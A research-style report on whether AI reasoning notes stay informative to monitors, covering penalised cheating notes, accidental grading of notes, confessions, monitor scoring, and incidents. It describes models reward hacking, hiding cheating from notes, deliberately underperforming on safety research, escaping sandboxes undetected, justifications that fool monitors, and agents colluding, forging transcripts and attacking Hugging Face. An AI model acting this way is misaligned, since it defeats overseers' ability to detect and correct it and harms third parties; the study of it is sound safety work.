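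Whether these models count as honest depends on the reader. A reader who knows *b* loses almost nothing, but one who takes the number at face value ships 74% of the batch, as the agent wanted. Hasani Balyani and colleagues correctly observe that the exaggeration gains the sender nothing against their statistical reader, but it would be the best possible message to a trusting reader. Real readers vary, and Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, cite experiments in which human receivers trusted biased messages too much or discounted them too heavily. The models' messages were also mostly bare numbers, so some may have been requests for an action rather than claims about *t*.

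Asking for honesty made almost no difference to how much the messages revealed. It also didn't stop the exaggeration, at least at the smallest gap. A third of the prompts at that gap asked for honesty, and only 0.5% of all reports there left out the added 0.01, so nearly all the reports from those prompts must have included it.

The researchers also checked whether the models could have played the equilibrium. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the gap. GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%, and the four original models never did. The researchers then gave the models an interval count for which no equilibrium exists, to test whether they were computing the intervals or just complying. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named a true equilibrium interval in 9% to 35% of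 its messages, but no other model exceeded 2%. The models may also have memorised the formula for the intervals, which is standard.

None of the models used the equilibrium without the hint, and doing so would not have benefited them. Against a reader that has learned the sender's habits, the sender's loss is *b*² under full disclosure, or 0.0144 at a gap of 0.12, compared with 0.0496 under the equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore say that their results don't show what the models would do where vagueness would benefit the sender. The experiment is also limited because the stake was only a number in a prompt.

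A reader can easily miss information that a message contains. The study's first analysis did so because it took the first number in each message as the report. It read "Interval 7" as 7 and an interval such as "0.51 to 0.74" as 0.51. GPT-5.5's hinted messages at the smallest gap scored 0.170 under this method and 0.540 after the researchers corrected it. They found the mistake only by reading the messages.

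### Penalising notes that reveal cheating

In the best-known experiment on training pressure, published in March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied an unreleased reasoning model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*, two ways of cheating spread to nearly all training tasks before staff fixed the flaws that allowed them. In one case, the model replaced 19 files of a software project with non-working copies until every test passed.

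The model often wrote its plans to cheat in its notes. Futurism's *Preeminent Prevaricators* reports that "Let's hack" was a frequent phrase, and that GPT-4o was generally effective at monitoring the model when it read the notes. So the notes were highly informative at this stage, although the model stood to score lower if training corrected its cheating.

The researchers then added a penalty for notes that revealed an intention to cheat. In a passage that BGR quotes, they report that this can slightly improve the agent's abilities. But the agent still learned to cheat, and the monitor could no longer detect it because the notes now hid the intention. They recommended that developers avoid such strong pressure on notes until researchers understand it better. Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* points out that the work had not been peer-reviewed at the time.

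A comparison of scores shows why a penalty could have this effect. Let *G* be the score the model gains by cheating, *P* the penalty when its notes reveal the cheating, and *c* the score it loses by cheating without writing the plan down.

| What the model does | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Does not cheat | 0 |
| Cheats and writes the plan in its notes | *G* − *P* |
| Cheats and leaves the plan out | *G* − *c* |

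If the penalty is larger than *c*, the model does better by leaving the plan out than by writing it down. Increasing the penalty further doesn't help, because silent cheating still beats honest work whenever *G* exceeds *c*. The penalty would stop the cheating only if the model did so much worse without writing the plan down that *c* exceeded *G*. Here the penalty falls on the candid note, whereas in the audit condition described earlier it falls on the lie.

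Models can also leave cheating out of their notes when nobody penalises the notes. Chen and colleagues trained models to exploit planted cues, and the models' notes mentioned the cues less than 2% of the time. At that rate, a developer who thinks there is a 50% chance that a model used a cue would lower that estimate only to 49.5% after seeing notes that don't mention it. According to *Lie to Me*, reinforcement learning based on final answers made notes somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

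OpenAI's coding model wrote about its cheating far more openly, probably because its cheating took more work. A model can copy an answer from a prompt without writing any reasoning, but replacing 19 files takes a series of steps. If this explanation is right, leaving the notes ungraded keeps the information that the model tends to write down anyway, but doesn't make it write down what it can easily leave out.

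### Graders that saw the notes by accident

The obvious precaution is to keep the notes out of the grader's input. OpenAI argues that a model trained this way learns to treat its notes as a private space where nothing it writes is punished. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* restated the company's commitment not to put direct optimisation pressure on the notes of its frontier reasoning models. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed that they mistakenly included the notes in some graders' input.

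Anthropic's largest known error exposed the reasoning notes to the reward function in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. The company disclosed the error in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the notes in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's notes were also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid exposing them.

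Redwood Research suggests that checking 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples were affected, the chance of finding at least one among 100 is over 99.9%, provided the checker knows what to look for. For an error affecting 0.01% of samples, the chance is only about 1%. A developer could catch rarer errors by automatically altering the notes in many samples and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood adds that Anthropic's own assessment of the risk from its models did not rely much on the models' notes.

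OpenAI found its errors by building a system that scans training runs for graders with access to notes. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the trajectories (recorded attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on the notes and asked Redwood Research to comment on a draft of its findings. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the evidence.

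First, OpenAI found that graders that could see the notes agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders without access to the notes agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. Second, a score for how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the notes stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got a similar score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Third, OpenAI deliberately graded notes in a set of experiments. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the properties of the notes that OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

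This is good evidence against a large effect. Redwood Research's reviewer judged that it removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and the grader marked it down each time. Training might then remove these remarks without changing the overall monitoring score. They would make up only about 15 in every million trajectories. (The review says 150, apparently because of an arithmetic error.)

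The comparison of graders can't rule out small effects either. Two graders with different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, which could hide a 1% effect from seeing the notes. If the training run used ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, that 1% effect would still involve up to 1.5 billion tokens. Most published experiments on how training changes notes probably use fewer tokens than that.

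The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the accident suppressed remarks about misaligned goals or similar matters. Even if it did, the notes would probably still reveal a harmful plan that the model had to work out in writing, but a developer would lose early evidence that something was wrong with the model's goals. Later models could also learn to leave out such remarks, since OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones.

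These accidents may matter less than the indirect pressure of grading answers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, mainly because they don't sharply separate notes from answers, so training on answers also shapes the notes. He gives no measurements to support this guess. If he is right, hiding the notes from graders is necessary to keep them informative, but it will not be enough.

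### Rewarding a separate report for honesty

OpenAI has also tried grading a self-report, but only for honesty. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second text, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

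A separate grader scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score affects only the training of the confession, and the usual scores for correctness, style and safety affect only the training of the answer. A model that cheats in its answer and admits it therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and gets more for the admission. In Crawford-Sobel terms, OpenAI is trying to reduce the gap *b* to zero for the confession alone.

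In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it had nothing to admit. That would be 8.8% of its violations if it broke its instructions half of the time, but 44% if it did so a tenth of the time. The true figure is probably closer to 8.8%, since the tasks were designed to provoke violations and OpenAI found that the model was very likely to confess to them.

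According to OpenAI, most failures happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. That is reassuring about the model's honesty, but the developer still doesn't learn about the violation. Confessions also remained accurate when the model wrote no notes before its answer, so they could be useful where notes are missing or uninformative.

The grader usually has no record of whether the model really broke a rule. OpenAI's explanation for why training still favours honesty is that a true account backed by evidence is generally easier to write than an invented one that convinces the grader. This amounts to a condition on the grader. Let *a* be the chance that it accepts a true admission and *d* the chance that it accepts a false denial. Training favours admissions only if

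*a* > *d*.

For the letter, *a* should be high and *d* low, because the grader can count the words. The condition is much less certain to hold for a claim about reasons. In the train example, a grader might find a false denial more convincing than a true admission.

OpenAI tested a milder form of this problem by using a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the grader in its answers, which got worse according to a stronger evaluator. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its violations. So a poor grader doesn't necessarily make confessions less accurate. However, OpenAI could measure this only because the stronger evaluator could still recognise the violations, so the experiment can't show what happens when no available evaluator can.

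The separation of rewards could also fail in practice. If a developer repeatedly discarded versions of a model that confessed often, it would select for models that confess less, either because they behave better or because they hide more. OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept, tested with relatively little computation and data. It also says confessions reveal misbehaviour but do not prevent it.

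### How well a model can control its notes on request

A model might also change its notes within a single conversation, without new training, if it had the ability and a reason to mislead a monitor. OpenAI and university researchers measured this ability with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary test problem with an instruction about the notes, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a particular word. The score is the share of notes that follow the instruction.

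The researchers tested 13 models. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 among them. OpenAI gives a range of 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models, but The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a higher maximum, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI may have left that model out because it was already a year old, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in its post.

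The models scored much higher, between 37.8% and 69.3%, when the instructions applied to their final answers. They also seemed to understand the instructions about their notes. For example, after writing in its notes that it had used a forbidden word, GPT-5.2 used the word four more times. Stronger models more often discussed the instruction in their notes, which would make an attempt at concealment easy to spot.

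Among open models from the same family, larger ones had somewhat more control. Longer reasoning reduced control, and so did reinforcement learning, which cut one small model's score by more than 90%. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores by up to four percentage points. OpenAI now reports the measure for new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to The Decoder, that model scored 0.3% on notes 10,000 characters long, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

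These scores are reassuring about one specific risk, that a model rewrites its notes on the spot to evade a monitor. They are weak evidence about the effects of training pressure, since the penalties in Baker and colleagues' experiment removed incriminating text without anyone instructing the model to hide it. The tests also measure how well a model follows a user's harmless request, and a model pursuing a goal of its own might do better or worse.

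Nobody knows why the scores are so low. Models may be unable to control their notes while they work on a problem. Or they may not have learned to, because training rewards following instructions in the answer but not in the notes. In the second case, a modest amount of training might raise the scores.

*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) supports the second explanation, at least for small models. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to write its notes in the style of a given persona. The model then also followed several kinds of instruction it had not seen in training, though less reliably when its notes were long. As the title indicates, such a model's notes can reveal less even though nobody trained it to evade a monitor. A developer who trains a model to write its notes in a certain style, perhaps to make them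 pleasant to read, may therefore accidentally make them less informative.

Models' limited ability to control their notes on request also doesn't guarantee that later models' notes will be as informative. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's notes contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

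## Tests of how much a reader learns from the notes

When a model's notes reveal less, the developer loses information only if the rest of the record doesn't contain it. For example, when an agent deletes a database, the command appears in a log, so anyone with the log can see the deletion without the notes. To find out what the notes add, researchers give one reader the system's actions and answers, give another the same material plus the notes, and compare their errors. The reader is nearly always another language model, which researchers call a monitor.

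METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports the percentage of runs that each monitor failed to catch, with the agent's reasoning hidden and with it visible. METR notes that hiding the reasoning makes comparisons between agents somewhat unfair. The monitor then sees everything written by a model that keeps no private notes, but only part of what a reasoning model writes. Comparing two monitors on the same agent avoids this problem.

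### Scoring a reader

A monitor can miss a bad run or flag an innocent one. The true-positive rate is the share of bad runs that it flags, and the true-negative rate is the share of innocent runs that it clears. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) follows OpenAI in multiplying the two:

combined score = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

Researchers write this score as g-mean² because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates. In the invented example below, each reader judges 100 bad runs and 100 innocent ones.

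| Reader | Bad runs flagged | Innocent runs cleared | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees actions and answers | 40 | 90 | 0.36 |
| Sees actions, answers and notes | 80 | 85 | 0.68 |
| Flags everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 0.25 |

A monitor that ignored the evidence and flagged a random share *q* of all runs would score *q*(1 − *q*), which never exceeds 0.25. A score reliably above 0.25 therefore shows that the monitor learned something from what it read. But a monitor can learn something and still score lower. One that flags 20% of the bad runs and none of the innocent ones scores only 0.20, although every alarm is correct.

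In this example, the notes add 0.32, the difference between the first two rows. We couldn't measure this by testing a monitor that reads only the notes, because the notes might repeat what the actions already reveal.

The score also gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight. A monitor that catches 90% of the cases it should flag and correctly clears 70% of the others scores 0.63. A monitor that catches 70% and clears 90% gets the same score, although the first raises three times as many false alarms.

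OpenAI says monitorability depends on both the model that writes the notes and the monitor that reads them, while *Monitorability as a Free Gift* treats it as a property of the first model alone. OpenAI's view fits the evidence better, since larger and more capable monitors generally did better at monitoring the same model, GPT-5 Thinking, and reasoning monitors improved when they had more time to reason. A score therefore applies to a particular pair of models, and a developer who changes the monitor has to measure monitorability again.

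### What OpenAI found in December 2025

In December 2025, OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by Guan and colleagues with 13 evaluations in 24 environments, the simulated settings where the agent works. Scoring a monitor requires a correct answer to compare its judgement with, and the study obtains one in three ways:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the agent's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
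- **Process tests** use problems with only a few valid solutions, which human experts list in advance, and ask the monitor which steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** use results that researchers can measure directly, such as whether the agent's code cheats, and ask the monitor to predict them.

In intervention tests, as in the cue experiments, the model would sometimes have given the hinted answer without the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the monitor's detection rate by the share of hinted answers that the hint explains. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it. The hint then explains 60 of every 80 hinted answers, or 75%. A monitor that attributes 60% of the hinted answers to the hint scores 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. However, a monitor that attributed all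 of them to the hint would get the top score of 1, so the measure needs a separate check for false alarms.

In almost every setting, OpenAI's monitors did substantially better with the notes than with actions and answers alone. OpenAI judged most frontier reasoning models of the time to be fairly but not perfectly monitorable. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a reader can detect reasoning about pleasing the user. This fits METR's expectation that notes help least with behaviour that takes little reasoning.

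Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Longer notes give the monitor more to read, but length doesn't fully explain the difference. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied OpenAI's tests to DiffusionGemma, which drafts and refines many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter notes than the corresponding Gemma model on every test but was about as easy to monitor.

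Reinforcement learning seemed to do little harm to monitorability, which rose early in two of OpenAI's large training runs and then changed little. OpenAI had reasons to expect a decline, because length limits encourage models to write less and a model may learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to lead to low-scoring answers. OpenAI warned that two runs are limited evidence and that much larger runs might have a different effect.

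To study model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training spanned a hundredfold range of computation. The researchers gave each model the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding tasks, and compared models at equal ability. A developer could often get similar results, with notes that are easier to monitor, by using a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. The developer would have to use more computation or accept slightly lower ability, a drawback OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one was well off the trend. The comparison also left out the extra time users would wait for longer reasoning.

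A developer can also ask a model follow-up questions. The researchers asked each model, with its original notes still in context, questions such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. Averaged over four OpenAI models, monitoring improved when the monitor could read the notes the models wrote while answering, especially where a model had first reasoned only briefly. Repeated questions improved it further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply. OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming in their answers but revealed more in their notes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, likewise found that models did not reliably report their cheating when asked. The models it studied also often cheated without reasoning about it in their notes.

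OpenAI later released code and data for many of the tests and added results for several older models to their system cards, the safety documents it publishes with each model. These tests become less informative as models behave better. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one outcome-property dataset available to outsiders, so there were no bad runs for a monitor to catch.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

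A monitor in these tests judges something the model has already done. An accurate explanation should also help a reader predict what the model would do if the question changed. In the train example, the model's explanation is that it worked out the answer from the two times. A reader who believes this should predict the same answer even if the colleague's figure changes to 3 hours 45 minutes.

To measure the benefit, researchers can show one reader the original question and answer and show another the explanation as well. Both then predict the model's answers to altered questions. Suppose the reader without the explanation is right 70% of the time and the other 79%. The gain is 9 percentage points, but the first reader was already right in most cases and could improve by at most 30. The gain as a share of the possible improvement is

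(0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30.

An explanation might raise this figure without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. If it contains a correct solution, the reader may learn from it how to solve the altered question, and most capable models would solve that question the same way. Researchers can test for this by swapping in an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer. If the replacement helps just as much, the improvement came from learning about the problem rather than the model.

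Some explanations can also make predictions worse even when predictions improve on average. If the colleague's figure did determine the answer, the model's explanation would lead the reader to predict 3 hours 35 minutes when the model would answer 3 hours 45 minutes. A reader without the explanation might have guessed correctly that the model tends to agree with colleagues. Developers who plan to rely on explanations should therefore count these cases separately.

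### GPT-6 Astra's notes reveal less

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a substantial fall in monitorability. OpenAI ran its standard tests on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol as the monitor for both. The monitor saw only the notes, only the actions and outputs, or the full record.

Astra scored lower than Sol on the full record and, for most note lengths, on notes alone. It scored higher on actions alone, so its notes added less than Sol's to what a reader could learn without them. Monitors that could read Astra's notes still did much better than those that saw only its actions.

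Most of the fall occurred because Astra wrote shorter notes than Sol and more often left them empty or nearly empty, so they lacked evidence that the monitor needed. OpenAI therefore also compared notes of equal length on each test.

| Test | Astra's notes compared with Sol's at equal length |
|---|---|
| Health questions with missing evidence | No worse |
| ShadeArena, where the agent has a hidden side task | Slightly worse when short, about level when long |
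| Impossible coding tasks | Worse when short, not when long |
| Health questions with a patient's opinion | Worse, even when long |
| Destructive actions | Worse, even when long |

The last two rows are the most worrying because longer notes didn't help. In these tests, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the reason Astra gave in its notes looked independent of that change. The patient's opinion is much like the colleague's figure in the train example. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary restructuring of code, while Sol more openly called it a way past the restriction. OpenAI attributes most of the gap on that test to the monitor's cutoff and doesn't regard the wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

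Only part of Astra's better score on actions alone is a real improvement. On two tests, its final answers mentioned the planted influence more often. In one ShadeArena task, however, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skillfully.

OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct grading pressure on Astra's notes, and it doesn't blame a change in architecture. It has found a correlation between Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning and its much greater control over its notes. Astra obeyed instructions about its notes in 60.9% of those of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Unlike in earlier models, this control grew markedly during reinforcement learning. Greater control need not make every kind of behaviour harder to monitor, since *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found across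 12 models that the relationship depended on the instruction and the test.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol. Both points are relevant to how dangerous Astra is. But the notes also revealed less in some tests that didn't tell Astra to hide anything, such as the health questions that included a patient's opinion.

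Deliberate underperformance is particularly hard to detect, because actions alone can't show whether a model failed on purpose. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed Astra adding unnecessary steps and abandoning working solutions on safety research. In most of these sessions, the notes contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors didn't flag a problem. The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks, and it met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work.

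Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, says they have no evidence that this was strategic. He thinks the model may find such tasks questionable but not want to refuse openly. Comparing many runs revealed a difference that monitors reading single runs had missed.

### Evidence from other models

The decline extends beyond Astra. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI systems was likely to change. UK AISI then used its tests of unreleased models to track the properties that make AI systems monitorable. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

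One of their experiments used a monitor that sees only actions. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with below 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

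This result matters because a developer who can no longer rely on a model's notes has to judge the model by its actions. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's actions were easier to judge than Sol's, while in the sandbox test, recent models were better at avoiding an alarm. These results don't contradict each other, because they involve different tasks and mostly different models. But the sandbox test is a reason not to assume that actions will make up for less informative notes.

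According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its notes better than GPT-6 Astra does. He adds that monitors with access to both notes and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### Problems that models solve without written notes

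A model's notes are hardest to falsify when it needs them to do the task. UK AISI tested how much models can do without notes by giving them mathematics problems and not letting them write out any working. It rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model in the tests had got beyond about 6 minutes.

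The times are estimates of the length of the problems, not of how long Astra took. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an earlier result from the institute that Astra solved half of the problems of up to about 30 minutes, almost eight times the length its nearest competitor managed. The system card reports a roughly tenfold increase. The accounts differ in detail, but both describe a large jump.

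A model that is not allowed to write notes might still write out its reasoning elsewhere, for example in its answer or in the commands it sends to other programs. OpenAI checked for this and found that Astra's advantage also appeared in tasks that required an immediate number, where there is nowhere else to write.

Astra could write false notes and still answer correctly on problems it can solve without notes, so the protection described earlier covers fewer of its tasks. METR tested its clue detector on older models, and some of the clues that those models could use only by writing notes might be easy enough for Astra to use without them.

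The 40-minute figure shouldn't be applied directly to other work. A competition problem is short to state and may depend on a few good ideas, whereas a plan to sabotage a company's software involves many files and surprises. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra cannot hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. If that is right, the main danger is misconduct it can carry out without writing down its reasoning. More such misconduct becomes possible as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

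The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers prefer architectures that need written notes for long chains of reasoning until other methods offer as much insight. Astra shows that a developer can follow this advice and still find that the model needs its notes for fewer and fewer tasks. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning, but Astra sometimes leaves its notes nearly empty anyway.

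### When the notes mislead the reader

Giving a monitor the notes can make it miss more violations. In a UK AISI test reported by the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra read records from a simulated security task in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full notes.

According to Exame, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the primary document for these figures, gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the decline. If both percentages come from the same records and each record counts once, the smallest number of records that fits is 37, with 7 misses in one condition and 19 in the other. With 37 records and independent readings, a 95% interval for the difference would run from about 12 to 53 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference,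 unless the records came from only a few scenarios and were much alike.

Exame reports only the violations the monitor missed, not its false alarms. If the notes also reduced false alarms, they might have made the monitor more cautious about flagging anything. But even with no false alarms, the monitor with notes would have a combined score of only 0.49. The monitor that saw only actions caught 81% of violations, so it would score higher unless it wrongly flagged about 40% or more of the innocent runs.

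One possible explanation is that the notes supplied a plausible justification for what the agent did. Suppose a monitor that sees only the actions puts the chance of a violation at 60%, and it flags anything above 50%. The notes include a statement that the user had approved a limited test. If such a statement appears in 90% of innocent runs and 80% of violations, the chance should fall only to 57%, and the monitor should still flag the run. But if the monitor overestimates how hard a good excuse is to write, and assumes that only 30% of violations come with one, it lowers its estimate to 33% and clears the run.

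OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a similar case, in which researchers told Astra to carry out a hidden sabotage task during ordinary coding work. In one run, Astra presented a forbidden change as a permitted test alongside genuine work, and a monitor that saw both its notes and its actions did not find it suspicious enough to flag. Yet in the same evaluation, Astra almost never escaped a monitor that had the full record and was set to catch as much as possible. Monitors that saw its actions also did much better than those that read only its notes. How a monitor weighs the agent's reasons may therefore matter as much as whether it sees them.

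The two Astra models may also share blind spots. UK AISI warns that models from one family can fail on the same cases, and one Astra model may readily accept the kind of justification that another tends to write. A monitor from a different company would be a useful comparison, but Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full notes. The institute says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. METR worked under a similar request when it studied GPT-5.

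A developer can limit the damage by using two monitors. The first judges the actions before anyone reads the notes. The second reads both the actions and the notes, and can add alarms but not cancel any. On the records in the British test, this pair would have missed at most 19% of the violations, but the developer would have had to review the false alarms from both monitors.

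## What records of incidents and everyday use show

Records of real work show what systems do on long tasks with real consequences, including things no test designer thought of. But unlike in cue experiments, the true reason for a system's action is seldom known, so investigators have to judge its notes by how well they fit the rest of the record.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

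In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

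METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and raw notes, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. To look for gaps in the transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board.

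Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It tagged the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack during its busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one motive.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
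| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tags don't settle the question, because most of the agents were tagged with both of the first two motives. GPT-5.6 Sol also picked a primary motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. This split is uncertain too, since an agent might look for records of other attempts to learn how the scorer had treated them. METR had no time to check the classifications in detail.

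The agents' earlier actions are better evidence. They had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so an answer key would have added little. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. Before the attack, most of their message board activity concerned ways to fool or tamper with the evaluation. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to set up scripts that would send the others information about the scorer.

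The agents' notes and messages explain why they broke into another company's servers when they already had the right answer, which would be hard to understand from their actions alone. They mistakenly believed that OpenAI would check the transcripts. It ran no such check, so an agent could have passed by handing in the flag it had generated. The agents wrote about this belief both to each other and in their notes, and they planned experiments around it, so they are unlikely to have made it up afterwards.

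The notes also rule out one innocent explanation, that the agents thought the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

### False logs and candid notes

In this case, part of the action log was false, although developers usually treat the log as fact and the notes as a claim about it. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make the transcript show one command while the system ran another. METR found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one of them, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent then wrote in its notes that the spoof had worked.

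The agents made no such effort to disguise their notes, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on notes, so the agents learned not to expect them to be graded. This explanation would fit the argument for leaving notes ungraded, but METR didn't test it, and the agents may instead have picked up an idea of how such scorers work from their training text.

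All the forgeries METR found were small, obvious experiments. Its search missed others, including those by the agent that had started the message board, and a skilful forgery would be designed to be hard to find.

METR is less sure about what the agents did not write. Its searches found frequent reasoning about getting past automated security checks, but only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. Yet one agent labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics, which looks like an attempt to mislead whoever reviewed it. The counts also depend on the instructions given to the model that reads the transcripts. A strict search found at least 20% of the agents wanted to tamper with their transcripts, while looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%.

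GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis had other flaws. One copy overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its write-up of the mislabelled change didn't make clear that the change was deceptive, and a second copy then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed any.

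The most direct test of the motive would have been to tell the same agents that nobody would read their transcripts and see whether they still attacked. The investigators also couldn't do this, because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated.

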